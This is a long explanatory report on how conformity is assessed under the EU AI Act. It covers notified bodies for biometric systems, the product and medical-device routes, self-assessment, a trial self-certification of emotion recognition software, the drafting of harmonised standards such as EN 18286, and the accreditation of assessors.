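Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which the Act itself provides for an outside assessment. The category includes systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into groups by their biometric data, or infer their emotions. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as those used to unlock a phone.

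The provider of such a system can choose between internal control and Annex VII only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must go to a notified body. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body is needed only for the restricted part. The delay in the standards affects biometric providers more directly than others because it takes away their option to assess themselves.

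Suppose a company develops cameras that compare the faces of people entering a football club's stadium with photographs of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, for which the Act has two extra rules. The logs must record when the club used the system, which database it searched, which images led to a match, and who verified the result. The club may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The company must design the system and its instructions accordingly.

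No harmonised standards yet cover all the requirements, so the company applies to a notified body. The assessor reads that the system wrongly flags one visitor in 10,000, but notices that the company took most of its test images in daylight and that few of them show people with dark skin. The notified body asks for new tests at evening matches with a more varied group. If the new results are still unconvincing, it tests the system itself. If it traces the errors to unrepresentative training data, it refuses the certificate, and the company has to retrain the system and apply again.

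The company cannot choose a private assessor if it supplies the system to the police or to immigration or asylum authorities. The market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body. The European Data Protection Supervisor has this role for systems supplied to EU institutions. In emergencies, an authority can allow a system to be used for a limited time before the assessment is complete, but only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. If there is an imminent threat to life, the police can start using the system before they request permission, but they must request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results.

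The Digital Omnibus introduced another special case by making the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems that the office supervises, such as a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. Having the provider apply to the Commission loosens the usual tie between the assessor and its customer, but the provider still pays the notified body directly.

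### The product route

The third procedure applies to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I. Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to the existing product-law assessment so that manufacturers do not need a second one. But product law contains many different procedures, and almost all of them were designed without AI in mind.

Jacobs and colleagues found that many of these procedures, such as Modules B, C, F and G, never include an audit of the quality management system (QMS), and that product laws seldom offer Module H1, which comes closest to Annex VII. The original Article 43(3) gave notified bodies the Annex VII powers to obtain data, demand tests and examine the model, but left out the points on assessing and monitoring the QMS. A boiler manufacturer could therefore combine type examination with random product checks without anyone outside the company looking at how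 it developed, updated or monitored the boiler's AI.

The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have made the QMS assessment compulsory, but it also deleted the sentence that applied the rules on data, tests and access to the model. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that this would have reversed the gap. A maker of radio equipment using Module H, which requires no examination of each design, could have had its organisation audited without any outsider examining the AI system.

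The European Union closed both gaps in the version it adopted in July 2026. The AI requirements are still part of the product assessment, but the quality management system assessment "shall also be undertaken". The powers to obtain data, demand tests and examine the model also apply, along with the rules on surveillance after approval.

| Version of Article 43(3) | Is the QMS assessed? | Is the AI system itself examined? |
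|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Only if the product procedure includes it | Yes |
| Commission's 2025 proposal | Yes | Not necessarily under Module H |
| Adopted text, July 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The boiler manufacturer's notified body must now also audit how the company develops and monitors its software. The manufacturer can limit the extra work by building the elements of Article 17 into its existing quality system. The result goes into the documents that product law provides for, because the legislators did not carry over the paragraph of Annex VII that creates a separate AI certificate.

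The new text is unclear on one case, that of a toy maker that fully applies harmonised standards and so needs no notified body. Its QMS must still be assessed, but Annex VII describes that assessment as a task for a notified body. A recital states that high-risk AI does not automatically require a notified body, so the toy maker presumably assesses its own QMS. The standards it must apply do not have to cover Article 17, so it could do without a notified body even if there is no harmonised standard for the QMS.

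### Diagnostic software in a medical device

Medical devices have their own assessment procedures instead of modules A to H. For example, a manufacturer of software that marks broken bones in X-ray images for a doctor would put it in class IIb, because a missed fracture could lead to surgery that the patient would otherwise not have needed. According to the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues, the manufacturer can then choose under the Medical Devices Regulation between a quality system audit with an assessment of technical documentation, and a type examination with verification of the products. The first option suits software better because there is no production line to check.

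The manufacturer writes a single technical file. For device law, the file must contain clinical evidence that the software finds fractures reliably and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For the AI Act, the manufacturer also describes where the X-rays came from, whether they cover children and older patients with brittle bones, how the software keeps logs, and how a doctor can notice and overrule a mistake. The notified body assesses the quality system and the file against both laws. It can ask for access to the images or for a new test on X-rays from a hospital that contributed no training data. The manufacturer then signs one declaration for both laws and affixes one CE marking with the notified body's number.

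Some details remain unsettled, including how much documentation a maker of similar AI medical devices must submit. Device law allows a notified body to examine the documentation of a representative product from a group of similar class IIb devices, but Annex VII of the AI Act requires the documentation of every AI system that the quality management system covers. A company with ten similar diagnostic programs may therefore have to submit ten files, when it had expected an assessor to study only one or two.

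The assessment route for diagnostic software could also change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules and amending the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation*, 2025). When legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus seven months later, they left medical devices in Section A. If they later moved them to Section B, as they did with machinery, Article 43 would no longer apply to diagnostic software, and device law would have to include the AI requirements.

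### Arguments for and against self-assessment

Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, a form of self-assessment, for the seven areas of Annex III other than biometrics, including employment, education, credit, policing and the courts. In recital 125, legislators considered it appropriate to limit outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience in product safety and the risks here were of a different kind. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to these areas through a delegated act, but must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough capable notified bodies. Self-assessment is therefore partly a response to a shortage of assessors, and legislators did not intend it as a permanent judgement that the risks are small.

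There are some good arguments for self-assessment. The provider knows its data and model better than an outside assessor can. It can test throughout development, when faults are still cheap to correct, whereas an outside assessor usually arrives near the end. Software also changes often, and every substantial modification requires a new assessment. If thousands of providers had to wait for a few notified bodies, improvements could be delayed along with risky changes. The provider remains legally responsible, and an authority can demand proof of compliance at any time. Outside assessment does not guarantee independence either, since the provider normally chooses and pays the assessor.

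The main objection is that the provider has an interest in the outcome and a lot of freedom in how it does the assessment. In the call-centre example, the same company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and declares the result good enough. American carmakers also certify their own products, but against crash tests that the regulator can repeat. An authority that wants to repeat the call-centre company's assessment must first decide whether 85 per cent agreement with recruiters was a sensible target.

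The harm from a hiring tool is also harder to notice. The owner of a car with faulty brakes soon has reason to complain, but a rejected applicant rarely learns that software gave her a low score, let alone that it gives low scores to other women with career breaks. An authority that relies on complaints and incident reports will therefore hear less about a hiring tool than about a dangerous car.

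The Act also treats missing standards inconsistently. If there are no harmonised standards, a biometric provider must use a notified body, and a toy maker loses the option to assess its own product. Both rules rest on the sensible idea that a company should not check itself against vague requirements. Under Article 43(2), however, the provider of a hiring tool can use internal control whether or not any standard exists, even though the requirements it must meet are just as vague.

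Limited capacity was a reasonable ground for starting with self-assessment, but it does not justify this difference. A notified body with little experience of hiring software might not do much better than the provider today, and it would also need a standard to assess against. In the short term, the stronger remedy may be for authorities to read the technical files of systems already on sale. The Act gives them that right, and these reviews would also produce the evidence the Commission needs before it can extend Annex VII.

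### A trial self-certification

There is little evidence so far on what happens when developers assess their own AI systems against such requirements. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) gives a detailed account of taking a facial emotion recognition system through a full cycle of assessment, improvement and reassessment. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which visitors watch a film whose plot changes according to the emotions the software detects in their faces through a webcam.

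Because there were no harmonised standards, the researchers used the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. This long questionnaire covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers had already applied it to the original software but could not correct the faults they found, because the developers no longer maintained the software. They therefore rebuilt the model from the published descriptions, tested and improved it, and completed the questionnaire again for reliability and fairness.

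The rebuilt model had to recognise anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right in about 54 per cent of cases, which looked tolerable for four categories, but closer tests showed that it chose between emotions by tiny margins. Its average confidence in its answers was about 27 per cent, when guesswork would give 25. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, was 1.38, close to the four-category maximum of about 1.39. The earlier document-based assessment had missed this. The training images came without any information on age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could have tested the system for fairness.

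The researchers built a larger network, added a third collection of images and used another program to estimate the missing demographic details. They also altered images to imitate poor light, headscarves and other conditions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
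| Largest gap between ethnic groups | Not measured | 7.9 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.6% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The trial is good evidence that a structured self-assessment can help developers find faults they would otherwise overlook and improve their systems. It also suggests that a provider who follows Annex VI by reading through its own documentation may miss a serious problem if the tests behind that documentation were too simple.

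The researchers measured accuracy before and after on different sets of images, so part of the gain may come from the change of test. Their demographic comparisons depend on another program's estimates about the people in the pictures. Higher confidence also doesn't prove that the new model is reliable. If 78.7 per cent is the average over all answers, its confidence is too high, because it is right only 68.2 per cent of the time.

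The trial also shows how much the outcome depends on the assessor's judgement. The system passed on accuracy because it exceeded a minimum of 60 per cent. The researchers considered a gap of almost eight points between ethnic groups acceptable. They accepted the poor result for people over 70 because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience, though they added that other uses would require a solution first. Each decision is defensible for an art project, but a provider selling a product would face the same decisions with more money at stake.

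The researchers state that their work does not establish compliance with the AI Act. They left out four of the catalogue's six areas, partly for lack of time, and did not assess a quality management system or a system for monitoring after sale. Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. Emotion recognition is also in the biometric category of Annex III, so without harmonised standards or common specifications, the provider of a system like this could not use internal control and would have to apply to a notified body. No outside assessor repeated the work, so the trial does not show what a notified body would have found that the developers missed.

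## How standards bodies turn legal requirements into technical ones

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and sufficiently representative data, and standards bodies work out what a provider must do to achieve them. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal has cited it. By late October 2026, the Journal had cited only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management system (QMS) that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI systems.

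### EN 18286, from request to citation

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act came into force, the European Commission sent a standardisation request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A request specifies which legal requirements the standards must cover, but the standards bodies write the technical content.

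The work went to JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Its working group on operational aspects drafted EN 18286, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The observers attend meetings and explain the law, but do not draft standards or vote.

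Drafting started late. Europe could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. But Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the AI Office judged it not fully aligned with the final Act. The standards bodies approved a project for a new European standard that October, seventeen months after the Commission's request.

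A draft then goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and have twelve weeks to vote. In JTC 21, seventeen partner and liaison organisations can also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. The working group revises the text, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then checks it against the Act and the request before deciding whether to cite it.

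| Date | Step for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission's request |
| October 2024 | Approval of the project |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | End of the formal vote |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption by CEN and CENELEC |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal |

iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the vote. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives the last two dates and identifies the citing act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The presumption of conformity has therefore been available since 14 October 2026, although providers will mainly need it from December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply.

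An annex to each harmonised standard lists the requirements that the presumption of conformity covers. The annex to CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), lists most of Article 17, the duty to monitor systems after sale, and the basic duty to draw up technical documentation. The entry for risk management applies only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The annex does not list the Act's requirements on data, human oversight or accuracy.

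EN 18286 therefore helps the maker of the call-centre hiring software with the first of the three checks under internal control, which covers the company's quality management system. The company still has no harmonised standard for judging whether the software itself is accurate and fair enough.

### Missed deadlines and unfinished standards

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the full set of standards, and then a second deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

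In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. The target for the whole set was the last quarter of 2026.

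When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a trade union found a serious gap in a draft on human oversight, the standard could still be published, and perhaps cited, with that gap in it. CEN-CENELEC called the measure temporary and stressed that the enquiry remains open to everyone. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote.

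The main standards still missing are these:

| Draft | Subject | Articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10, in support of prEN 18284 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

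Other drafts cover more specialised matters, such as how to evaluate software that processes language or images. According to Nannini and colleagues, none of the six in the table had reached public enquiry in early 2026. The risk management draft reached that stage in May. On 21 October, the European Parliament's researchers still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development, so at least some seemed unlikely to meet the end-of-year target.

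EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the Official Journal would cite the risk management standard in about May 2027, seven months before the rules for hiring tools and other listed uses apply. The shortcut could save some time, but a delay to one draft can hold up another. The risk management draft incorporates parts of prEN 18229-1, and the dataset draft relies on the bias draft. Providers can prepare from the drafts, but they may have to redo work if the final text or the Commission's review changes a requirement.

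The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose AI models and refers their developers to a voluntary code of practice that gives no presumption of conformity.

### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the 2024 Act, the Commission can write technical rules itself, known as common specifications. It may adopt them if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no harmonised standard on the same requirements cited in the Official Journal, or expected to be cited there within a reasonable period.

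Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are less voluntary, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject in the Official Journal, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, so the Commission has a case for using its power to adopt common specifications. These would be free to read, and a public institution would be accountable for them. They would also let providers of biometric systems assess their own systems again. But the Commission would need much of the expertise now in JTC 21, and would probably turn to the same companies and specialists for it. It would also have to settle the same technical questions, with less time to test the answers with people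 who build these systems. So far, the EU has responded to the delays mainly by postponing the rules.

A short common specification could be worth the effort for a single urgent gap, such as accuracy tests for face recognition. Writing one for the whole set of standards makes less sense while most of the drafts are well advanced.

### Why a management certificate is not enough

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its work with AI. Under the standard, the organisation sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, trains staff, audits itself and corrects its mistakes. Related documents include ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on impact assessments, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that issue the certificates.

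Such a certificate concerns the organisation. An auditor checks, for example, that the company has a procedure for finding bias and looks at records from a few projects to see whether staff follow it. The auditor does not have to run the company's hiring software or decide whether its error rates are acceptable. The company could set a very lenient limit, test the software against it as the procedure requires, and keep its certificate even if the software rejects women with career breaks. The certificate may also cover only one department or a different product line.

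Good management still matters, because a company that records its tests and investigates complaints is more likely to notice and correct the problem with career breaks. But the certificate is evidence about the company's management practices, so a buyer who wants to know about the software needs its test results.

A QMS that conforms to EN 18286 likewise does not prove that any particular AI system meets Articles 9 to 15, but the standard ties the organisation's procedures much more closely to the law and to each product. The right-hand column below describes the enquiry draft.

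| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Aim | Responsible management of AI, in line with the organisation's own objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Choice of measures | The organisation selects controls from a list and explains what it leaves out | The provider must meet every applicable requirement |
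| Individual systems | Covered through the organisation's general processes | Requirements, test plans, test results and technical documentation for each system |
| After sale | General monitoring and correction | Monitoring of each system in use, and reports of serious incidents to authorities |
| Presumption of conformity under the AI Act | No | Yes, within the limits of its annex |

A major obstacle to using ISO/IEC 42001 was that an organisation can leave out any of the 38 controls in its annex that it considers irrelevant, as long as it gives reasons. Smith, who co-wrote the study by Nannini and colleagues, explains that a harmonised standard may not leave such decisions to the provider. Otherwise, a company could omit a control that the law requires and still claim to follow the standard.

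The two standards also define quality differently. The CEN-CENELEC draft, EN 18286, defines it as meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality also includes what customers expect. Under EN 18286, an employer's satisfaction with how quickly hiring software produces a shortlist would not make up for discrimination by that software.

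A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to start again, because the draft adapts several passages from that standard, including those on management's duties, quality objectives and the correction of faults. An annex shows which chapters correspond. It lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance, or for the chapter on suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, so most of a certified company's new work will probably be in those areas.

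### What a testable clause needs

An inspector can test a lift's overspeed governor because the standard names a quantity, a limit and the test conditions. A clause on bias in hiring software would similarly need a metric, a threshold and a population to measure it on. It might read: "The share of qualified applicants whom the software rejects shall not differ between women and men by more than three percentage points in a representative sample of the applicants for whom the provider intends it."

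The metric is already controversial. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for call-centre jobs through the software, and a panel of recruiters judges which are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 50 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 45% | 31% |

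The software wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the qualified applicants in both groups, so the gap is zero and it passes the test in the clause. If the clause compared the share of all applicants who reach the shortlist, the same software would have a gap of 14 points and fail. Improving the software a little would not let it pass both tests, because equal error rates produce unequal shortlists when the groups contain different shares of qualified people, unless the software is no better than chance.

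Which test is right depends on what fairness is thought to require and on how far the recruiters' idea of "qualified" can be trusted. If recruiters mark applicants down for career breaks, the software can copy their prejudice and still score perfectly on the first test. A statistician can explain these consequences to a committee, but cannot choose between the tests on technical grounds.

The size and makeup of the test population raise practical problems. With the numbers in the table, the margin of error for the gap in wrongful rejections is almost six percentage points either way, so the test could not reliably distinguish a fair system from one that exceeds a three-point limit. To reduce the margin to three points, the provider would need about 1,400 qualified applicants of each sex. For smaller groups, such as women over 60 from an ethnic minority, a company may never collect enough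 data. The clause would therefore also have to specify a sample size or a level of confidence. A result for applicants in Warsaw may not hold in Lisbon, where people have different qualifications and write their CVs differently.

Like the Act, the drafts leave the threshold open. The QMS draft requires test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but the provider writes the plans. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk and expressly does not specify acceptable levels. The company that sells the hiring software would still choose its own threshold if it followed both standards.

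There are sensible reasons not to set a fixed error rate. The standards apply to every sector, and no single rate could suit both hiring software and a device that detects falls by elderly people. A fixed number could also become a target. If a standard included a public set of test CVs, developers could tune their software to those CVs without improving it on others. A carmaker that tunes a car to pass a crash test at least has to build a stronger car.

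A fixed number can also become outdated quickly because the technology changes faster than standards do. Nannini and colleagues found this problem in cybersecurity. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, are open to new kinds of attack. Security researchers classified these attacks only after the drafting cycle for prEN 18282, so the working documents of January 2026 did not yet reflect their findings.

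Procedural rules are still useful when they set no numerical limits. Under the QMS draft, a provider must write unambiguous, testable requirements, set its limits in the test plan, and describe the conditions well enough for someone else to repeat the test. An authority can then check whether the provider met its own limit or quietly changed it after a bad result. The authority would find it much harder to show that the original limit was too lenient, especially once the risk management standard carries a presumption of conformity. Narrower standards for particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, would be the natural place to set numerical limits.

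### The comparison with medical devices

Medical device makers have worked with similar standards for decades. The main one for risk management, ISO 14971, first appeared in 2000. Under it, a manufacturer lists the hazards of its device, estimates how likely and severe each harm is, decides which risks are acceptable, reduces the rest, and collects information after sale to check its estimates. Like the AI draft, ISO 14971 does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so the absence of numbers in the draft is not in itself a sign of weakness.

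IEC 62304, published in 2006, covers the development of medical software. It sorts software into three classes according to the worst injury a failure could contribute to: none for class A, a non-serious injury for class B, and serious injury or death for class C. Manufacturers must document and test software in higher classes more thoroughly, but the standard sets no maximum number of errors. It was written for conventional software, in which a programmer can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code. If a trained model misses fractures in older patients, there is no such line to correct, so its maker has to look for the cause in the data.

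The medical standards work as well as they do partly because makers also face outside checks and doctors largely agree on which errors are worse. The maker of the software that marks broken bones in X-rays sets the target for how many fractures it must find, but can compare that target with what radiologists achieve, must support it with clinical evidence, and has to convince a notified body. Doctors largely agree that missing a hip fracture is worse than missing a crack in a toe. The maker of the hiring software has no comparable benchmark or outside assessor, and there is no agreed scale for comparing an unfair rejection with, say, a loss of privacy.

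Device makers can also use many narrower standards. In January 2026, the Commission updated its list of cited standards on subjects such as neurosurgical implants and the connectors on medical tubes, according to DIN Media's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026). Connectors are easy to standardise because a standard can give feeding tubes and intravenous lines different dimensions, so that a nurse cannot join them by mistake, and anyone with a gauge can check the part. AI has few such measurable safeguards so far, and JTC 21 began with the general standards, which leave the most to the provider's judgement.

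### The dispute over who writes the rules

Standards bodies are private organisations, and companies with an interest in the outcome can pay employees to spend years on their committees. Few people object when these committees set the width of a connector, but under the AI Act the same procedure also affects equal treatment, privacy and access to work.

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, argues that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM, Huawei and other large companies were deeply involved in writing permissive standards that could weaken the EU AI Act. It also argues that civil society groups were outnumbered and short of money. The report draws on interviews with more than ten people active in standard-setting, and on public documents and social media. This is reasonable evidence that companies have a strong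 presence, but it does not show which clauses they weakened.

The European Commission (2025) replied that many more experts in fundamental rights were taking part than in standards work for other product-safety laws. It named the consumer organisation ANEC, the trade union confederation, the children's rights group 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit. CEN and CENELEC describe participation in JTC 21, which has a task group on inclusiveness, as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. When the national bodies approved EN 18286 in June 2026, ANEC said that its experts had contributed from the beginning and called the standard a stronger safeguard for consumers (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)).

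Taking part does not give every organisation equal influence. At the enquiry stage, the national standards bodies vote, while organisations such as Equinet comment. One expert from a charity also cannot follow a dozen drafts as closely as a company with a standards department can. The QMS draft includes an annex on consulting the people an AI system may affect, and describes consulting workers as "essential" for recruitment systems. But the annex is only informative, and the corresponding clauses use the phrase "should consider" for consultation by providers, which in standards is a recommendation. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies or ordinary compromise produced this wording.

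Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of the working group that drafted EN 18286. In August 2025, the Commission answered that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Outsiders therefore cannot verify either the claim that a few companies dominate the committee or the claim that it is balanced. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish affiliations and minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

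In February 2026, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private activity and that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. It pointed out that it issues the request for standards, receives a report every six months that must also describe the participation of small firms and civil society, and reviews each finished standard before citing it. About a dozen officials rehearsed this review in February 2025 by examining all the drafts. The European Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

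These controls are substantial, and the Commission showed by refusing to accept ISO/IEC 42001 that it is willing to reject a standard industry already uses. They work best when a draft plainly misses a legal requirement, and less well when the law is vague, because a reviewer can hardly conclude that a lenient clause contradicts the word "appropriate".

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have strengthened the critics' case. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective building material in Ireland, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor closely how standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and the standards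 bodies sold them. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

The second judgment means that a rejected job applicant or a small software company can ask the Commission for a cited standard instead of buying it. The judgment covers only finished standards and does not require standards bodies to put their whole catalogue online for free. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court did not decide whether the public also has a right to see minutes and lists of participants.

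On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Publishing participants' affiliations and meeting minutes would be a modest step that would not give a charity more staff, but would let outsiders see who proposed a weak clause and who opposed it.

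The drafts also complicate the critics' objection, because JTC 21 leaves the thresholds open. Each provider, rather than the committee, decides how much discrimination is acceptable in its own product, usually in a file that only authorities may see. A committee with trade unions and equality bodies among its members would make that decision more openly, even if companies held most of the seats.

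## Who carries out third-party assessments and who checks them

A notified body is usually a private company, and the firm whose product it assesses pays for the assessment. EU law therefore requires public institutions to oversee notified bodies. A national accreditation body examines whether the company is competent and impartial, and a notifying authority, usually a ministry or regulator, decides whether the company may carry out assessments under a particular law.

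### From national authority to notified body

Under Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, each EU country must name at least one notifying authority. The authority may not sell assessments or advice, and officials who examine an application may not decide on it. An applicant describes the types of AI system it wants to assess and normally attaches an accreditation certificate. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the certificate is the preferred proof of competence, but an applicant without one can submit other evidence, which the authority must then verify.

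If the authority is satisfied, it designates the applicant and informs the Commission and the other member states. This official message is the notification, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains. Only notified bodies may carry out third-party assessments under the Act. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. The Commission gives each notified body a number and must keep a public list of these bodies, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 35*.

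The assessment body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design or market high-risk AI systems, and they may not work as consultants where this could compromise their judgement. It needs liability insurance and enough permanent staff who understand the relevant technology and data. It can subcontract work only if the provider agrees, and it remains responsible for the result.

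The notifying authority monitors the bodies it has designated and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. If the Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate and, if the country fails to act, withdraw the designation itself. Accreditation bodies also recheck the companies they have accredited. As the final check, the accreditation bodies themselves must undergo evaluation by their counterparts in other EU countries.

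### What the accreditation standards require

An accreditation body uses different international standards for different kinds of assessor.

| Standard | Work covered | Main requirements | Role in AI assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, processes and services | People who did not evaluate the product must take the decision; the body may not have designed the product or advised on it | Preferred for Annex VII and most product procedures |
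| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditing and certifying management systems | A first audit in two stages, yearly surveillance audits, and a new full audit every three years | Preferred for some uses of Module H, with proof of product knowledge |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspecting products, installations and designs | Inspectors with the expertise to judge the item, and a defined degree of independence | Preferred for three product procedures |
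| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifying AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 | The rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus AI expertise and enough time for each audit | Voluntary certificates only |

The European association of accreditation bodies recommends a standard for each procedure. Its recommendations are not binding, but they help countries apply the same criteria. It chose ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII because the assessor has to examine technical documentation as well as audit the quality management system (QMS).

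The choice of accreditation standard affects what an assessor can find. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone shows that a company can audit an organisation but, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, not that it can assess a technical system. Where this standard is preferred, the association therefore requires auditors to show that they can also make professional judgements about the product. Inspection bodies accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, by contrast, lack the competence to assess a QMS. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that this left no gap in practice, but they wrote before the Digital Omnibus made a QMS assessment part of every product procedure. An inspection body will now need further accreditation or a partner to carry out the whole procedure.

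An auditor who meets ISO/IEC 42006 can certify how the maker of the call-centre hiring software manages its AI projects, but meeting that standard does not qualify the auditor's employer to assess a biometric system under Annex VII.

### Annex XIV and the scope of a designation

A company that can test gas boilers may know little about face recognition. The Digital Omnibus therefore added Annex XIV, a list of 22 codes that applicants and authorities use to define what a notified body may assess. Eleven AIP codes stand for the product laws in Section A of Annex I. Three AIB codes cover remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Eight AIH codes describe the technology, including separate entries for systems that process text, images or structured data.

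An assessor needs a code for the product or use and one for the technology:

| AI system | Product or use | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium cameras that look for banned supporters | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Software that marks broken bones in X-rays | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Boiler software that works from sensor signals | AIP 0110, gas appliances | AIH 0202, signals and audio |

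Hiring and credit-scoring tools have no code of their own because their providers use internal control. If the Commission extended third-party assessment to them, it would also have to add codes for them, which it can do through a delegated act.

Some technology codes are very broad. AIH 0301 covers all generative AI, so the same code applies to systems that draft medical reports and systems that produce synthetic speech. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that fit nowhere else, including AI agents. A notifying authority can still ask an applicant for evidence of narrower skills, but a provider that looks up a body in the public list will learn little from these two codes.

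### The single application and the temporary powers

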